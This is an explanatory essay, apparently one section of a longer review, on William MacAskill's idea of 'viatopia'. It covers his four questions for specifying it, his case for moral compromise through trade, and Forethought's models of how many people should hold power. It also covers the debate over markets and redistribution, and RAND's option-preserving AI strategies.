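MacAskill doesn't expect the bare concept of viatopia to guide anyone. In the January 2026 essay, he wrote that "some sufficiently-specified conception" of it should be society's north star, and he promised later essays on what viatopia might look like in practice. None of the twelve items that Forethought published in its newsletter between 17 October and 18 November 2026 is a sequel, though two cover the related dangers of a small group seizing extreme power and a first mover locking everyone else out of space. The 80,000 Hours interview and other work at Forethought give more detail.

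### Four questions for a specification

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill listed the main questions that a description of viatopia has to answer:

- How widely should a society spread power? The possibilities run from a single ruler to global democracy, or something even more dispersed.
- Who should have power? It could be the members of one society or all humans, and perhaps also AIs and future generations.
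- When should people make the major decisions? Some arguments favour settling a few big matters early, others favour leaving as much as possible to later.
- How should they decide? They could vote or use auctions and markets, and there are many kinds of each.

He said the questions matter more than his present answers, which change a lot. The answers depend on one another. For instance, if AIs can vote and anyone with enough computers can make more of them, power that starts out widely shared in a society might not stay that way.

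Forethought's own newsletter has already published disagreement about how long the reflection should take. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another podcast suggested perhaps a million years. Torges's impression is that thinkers in the field now take seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough. He thinks this confuses reflection that discovers facts, which AI can greatly speed up, with reflection that changes what people value, which happens at a human pace.

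Someone who believes in moral facts could answer that discovering what is good is also a kind of learning. But people would still have to come to care about what they had learned. If Torges is right, a viatopia might have to last for generations, which would make the stability on MacAskill's list much harder to achieve.

### Why MacAskill favours compromise

MacAskill sees three routes to a near-best future. He calls the first "easy eutopia" and thinks it is the common-sense view. On this view, people get rid of dictatorship, poverty and ill health and let everyone live freely, and technology provides most of what else is needed. If this is right, he says, viatopia isn't a very interesting idea, because society will probably reach it anyway. He and Wiblin reject this view. They think the best future also needs a great deal of whatever is most valuable, and that the most valuable things are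 probably much better than things that closely resemble them.

Under convergence, most people with power come to share the correct moral view and act on it. MacAskill says that people who doubt there is a correct view can substitute the one they would hold after ideal reflection. He is very unsure how much agreement reflection would produce. Large parts of humanity might reach the same view, or all 8 billion people might still disagree. If many did converge, he suspects the cause would be something about reality itself, such as a conscious experience that nobody could have without believing it to be good, but he doesn't think anyone should count on that.

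MacAskill finds compromise the most promising. A small fraction of people with the right values might be enough, provided they can trade with everyone else. In his main example, a total utilitarian, who thinks the universe's value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives in it, compromises with someone who has more ordinary concerns, such as preserving Earth's biosphere. The second person looks after the resources nearby, and the utilitarian goes to other star systems to create as many happy lives as possible. He thinks each might achieve 99.99% of what they would have with complete control.

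The deal works without any agreement about ethics, because Earth is a negligible part of what the utilitarian wants and nearly all of what the other person wants. If they split everything equally instead, the utilitarian would lose half the stars and the other person half the Earth.

This preference makes viatopia a good deal more specific, because it makes trade central and worldwide moral agreement optional. That weakens Wei Dai's objection that most people can't reflect well, since only a minority would have to. But the minority must own something to trade with, and agreements must be reliable across enormous distances and very long times. The majority must also let the minority pursue what it values. MacAskill worries that utilitarians might want to create some especially blissful state of mind and that the rest of society would ban it. His version of viatopia therefore seems to need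 limits on what a majority can forbid, even if most decisions are democratic.

Trade also helps much less when both sides want all the resources. MacAskill imagines two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about which experiences are best. Each controls half of the universe's resources and could create a best feasible future, by their own standards, with all of them. If neither sees any value in what the other creates, each gets 50% of what they want. They could do better by filling the universe with some hybrid form of life, but only if both considered it more than half as good as their own ideal. MacAskill guesses that such a hybrid usually wouldn't exist.

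He adds that each group might consider the other's favourite lives a tenth as valuable as its own. Splitting the resources would then give each group 55%, with 50% from its own half and 5% from the other. That is above the 50% threshold in MacAskill's formal definition but well below the 90% he requires of a near-best future. With three equal groups, the figure falls to 40%, which is below both thresholds.

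Groups can still trade over side effects. Wiblin's example is a faction that causes suffering only because doing so makes another project cheaper, so people who care about suffering could pay for a design that causes less of it. MacAskill thinks that with better ways of making such agreements, people who care about animals could pay meat-eaters to end factory farming, though perhaps not all animal farming. He expects fewer of these opportunities on a cosmic scale, where rivals might see each other's projects as worthless rather than harmful.

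Paying people to stop doing harm also encourages threats. Someone could plan the worst possible factory farm to collect money for not opening it, and the buyer might never know whether the plan was sincere. MacAskill calls extortion his biggest worry about the scheme. He says we still need a system that rewards honest trade without rewarding people who blackmail others, misrepresent their values or change their own minds to gain bargaining power. Without one, the groups most willing to do terrible things could get the best deals.

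### How many people should hold power?

David Mathers had noticed that the January essay left out the concentration of power. In the interview a month later, MacAskill described himself as "very pro distribution of power". He said that many people who worry about existential risk instead think the world would be safer if very few actors, perhaps only one, were able to build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible bioweapon. MacAskill calls this "not an insane view", but thinks it is unlikely to lead to a near-best future.

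MacAskill's formal definition permits one-person rule, but he opposes it because of what he expects of real rulers. He argues that a single ruler would probably have the wrong moral view, even after reflecting, and that the people who win absolute power are worse than average, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Once in power, they also have no equals to argue with them, so they are less likely to improve their values.

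Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, addresses the question with rough numbers. One of its models, credited to MacAskill, divides powerful people into three types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing beings, which is the correct goal in the model. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, and "easygoers" are satisfied with a pleasant life in or near the Milky Way. Society auctions off space, the easygoers buy the nearby parts, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. The value of the future in this model is the bodhisattvas' share of what they and the rivals own.

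If *N* people hold power, and *p* and *q* are the proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals in the population, the expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person of either type is in power. In Forethought's example, both proportions are 1 in 10,000. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer.

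| People with power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |

Going from one ruler to 10,000 helps enormously, because a small group will probably contain no bodhisattva. Adding more people after that brings little benefit, and it adds considerable danger if destroyers exist. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, so it gives this danger less weight.

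Even without destroyers, the average can't rise above 50% when rivals are as common as bodhisattvas. For the average to reach 90%, bodhisattvas would have to outnumber rivals nine to one. Spreading power more widely can't produce that ratio, so a compromise viatopia also depends on how many people have good values to begin with.

Another of Forethought's models concerns "moral public goods", things that everyone values a little but nobody would pay for alone. Suppose each person values a unit of spending on the shared good *m* times as much as a unit spent on their own project. If all *N* people contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile only when *N* is at least 1/*m*. People who value the shared good a thousandth as much as their own project would need a thousand participants. Forethought guesses that *m* could be anywhere from 1 down to a millionth,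 so the benefits of adding people continue up to about a million. This model matters most when rivals are common, since moral public goods give them something to fund together.

Having equals to argue with should also improve people's reflection, but Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 powerholders. Overall, it puts the best number of powerholders at between about 10,000 and a million. The estimate depends heavily on guesses, including a proportion of bodhisattvas that ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. Forethought also assumes that powerful people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen humans do, but the members of a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike.

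These models support MacAskill's case against rule by a dictator or a small junta much better than they support global democracy. A million people is about one in 8,200 of those now alive. Forethought says the true optimum is probably higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people often get it, and the kind of people who succeed. It still concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups matters more than preventing milder concentrations of power, such as those caused by rising wealth inequality.

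### Rival designs

MacAskill's preference for compromise still leaves room for institutions as different as the long reflection and Nozick's meta-utopia. Simon, the forum user who had asked how viatopians and protopians differ, suggested regulated markets instead. He would ensure that there was more than one superintelligence, and have governments tax activities according to the harm they do to others. A good future could then emerge from people's choices without anyone designing it.

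Simon based this on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he took to show that markets maximise social welfare when there are no market failures. Toby Ord replied that this is a common misunderstanding. The first theorem is that under suitable conditions, including competition and no uncompensated harms to others, markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Ord pointed out that such an outcome can be terrible, since it can be Pareto-efficient for one person to have a wonderful life while 8 billion others live in misery. He wasn't sure that Simon's rules would permit anything so extreme, but they would permit billions of people to remain as poor as they are today.

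According to the second theorem, under further conditions, markets can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome, including the best one, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. Ord noted that reaching a good outcome often depends mostly on the redistribution. Simon agreed that he had given it too little emphasis in his comment and restated his idea as markets plus redistributive taxes. He argued that governments already have institutions for this, which might keep up as the economy grows, so they are a sensible place to start.

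Ord's correction applies to MacAskill's compromise too. Voluntary trade can make every party better off, but it doesn't make their starting positions fair or good. Those positions matter a great deal when rivals all want the same galaxies, since each can expect to get roughly what its initial wealth will buy, though they hardly matter to the utilitarian who wants distant galaxies that nobody else cares about.

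Simon also suggested an evolutionary approach, in which people keep many types of civilisation going, allow them to change, and arrange for the ones with the highest welfare to spread. The last step is difficult because a civilisation can also spread by being aggressive.

All of these designs could count as viatopias, but people can't pursue all of them at once. A market in space resources would start allocating galaxies that the long reflection would leave unallocated. The long reflection also works best if people's views converge, whereas markets can work through compromise. Aiming for viatopia doesn't determine which design to pursue, but a government deciding whether to sell rights to an asteroid would need to know which one it was meant to build.

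Jordan Arel, another forum user, has written several essays on viatopia. One of them, *Why Viatopia is Important*, addresses how to maximise both human agency and the value of the future. In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Arel proposed that viatopia should lead to a more definite goal, "deep reflection", in which society has worked out how to reach a high-value future and is likely to act on what it has learned. Arel has also proposed a research programme to produce 200 to 300 possible interventions and study the best in more depth. The programme would add a lot of detail, but so far it is mostly a plan for further research.

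### Turning open options into policy

MacAskill had already collected some practical measures in 2025, in his Forethought paper *How to Make the Future Better*, part of the *Better Futures* series. To keep options open, people could prevent autocracy after AGI arrives, delay decisions about who governs space, make new global institutions explicitly temporary, and try to slow the intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up its own development. To steer the future, they could improve the governance of superintelligence and work on giving AI good values as well as keeping it under control. MacAskill cautions that these are only potential actions at this stage and that he describes them briefly.

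These measures are specific enough to argue about, and some conflict with his other aims. Temporary institutions, for example, keep options open but provide less stability, which his preferred route especially needs. The utilitarian has little reason to give up a claim to Earth in exchange for distant galaxies if the authority that guarantees the deal will expire in 20 years. Perhaps a constitution could make a few trade rules permanent and let everything else lapse, but someone would have to choose those rules early.

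RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, has gone further in turning a similar aim into policy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which starts from the view that nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. RAND therefore wants the United States to spend money now so that it can choose well later. The measures fall into four groups:

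- investing in AI safety, human agency and ways to share the technology's benefits
- monitoring advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, and developing technology to verify international agreements
- overhauling national security institutions for AI
- preparing citizens, companies and government to respond, for example with emergency plans and better information

RAND also describes strategies the country might later have to choose from, including dominating AI development, developing AI jointly with China, pursuing a verified global halt, and using force against foreign programmes if necessary. It identifies five uncertainties that bear on the choice, such as how close the danger is and whether countries can cooperate on restraint. If danger is close, policymakers should favour strategies that buy time and build defences. If it isn't, the case for faster development gets stronger.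 MacAskill's list has no such rules for changing course as evidence comes in, though he could add some without changing the concept of viatopia.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a second RAND strategy, also aims to maximise decision-makers' long-term options. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

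RAND's task is easier than MacAskill's in one important respect, because it is advising one government with a budget and known rivals, so it can say whose options it wants to keep open. MacAskill wants to preserve options for humanity, and the two aims can conflict. For example, keeping open the option of destroying foreign AI programmes gives Washington more choice and everyone else less. Viatopians could adopt RAND's emergency plans and verification technology unchanged, but they would have reason to resist its goal of securing American geopolitical advantage if that meant concentrating power in one country.
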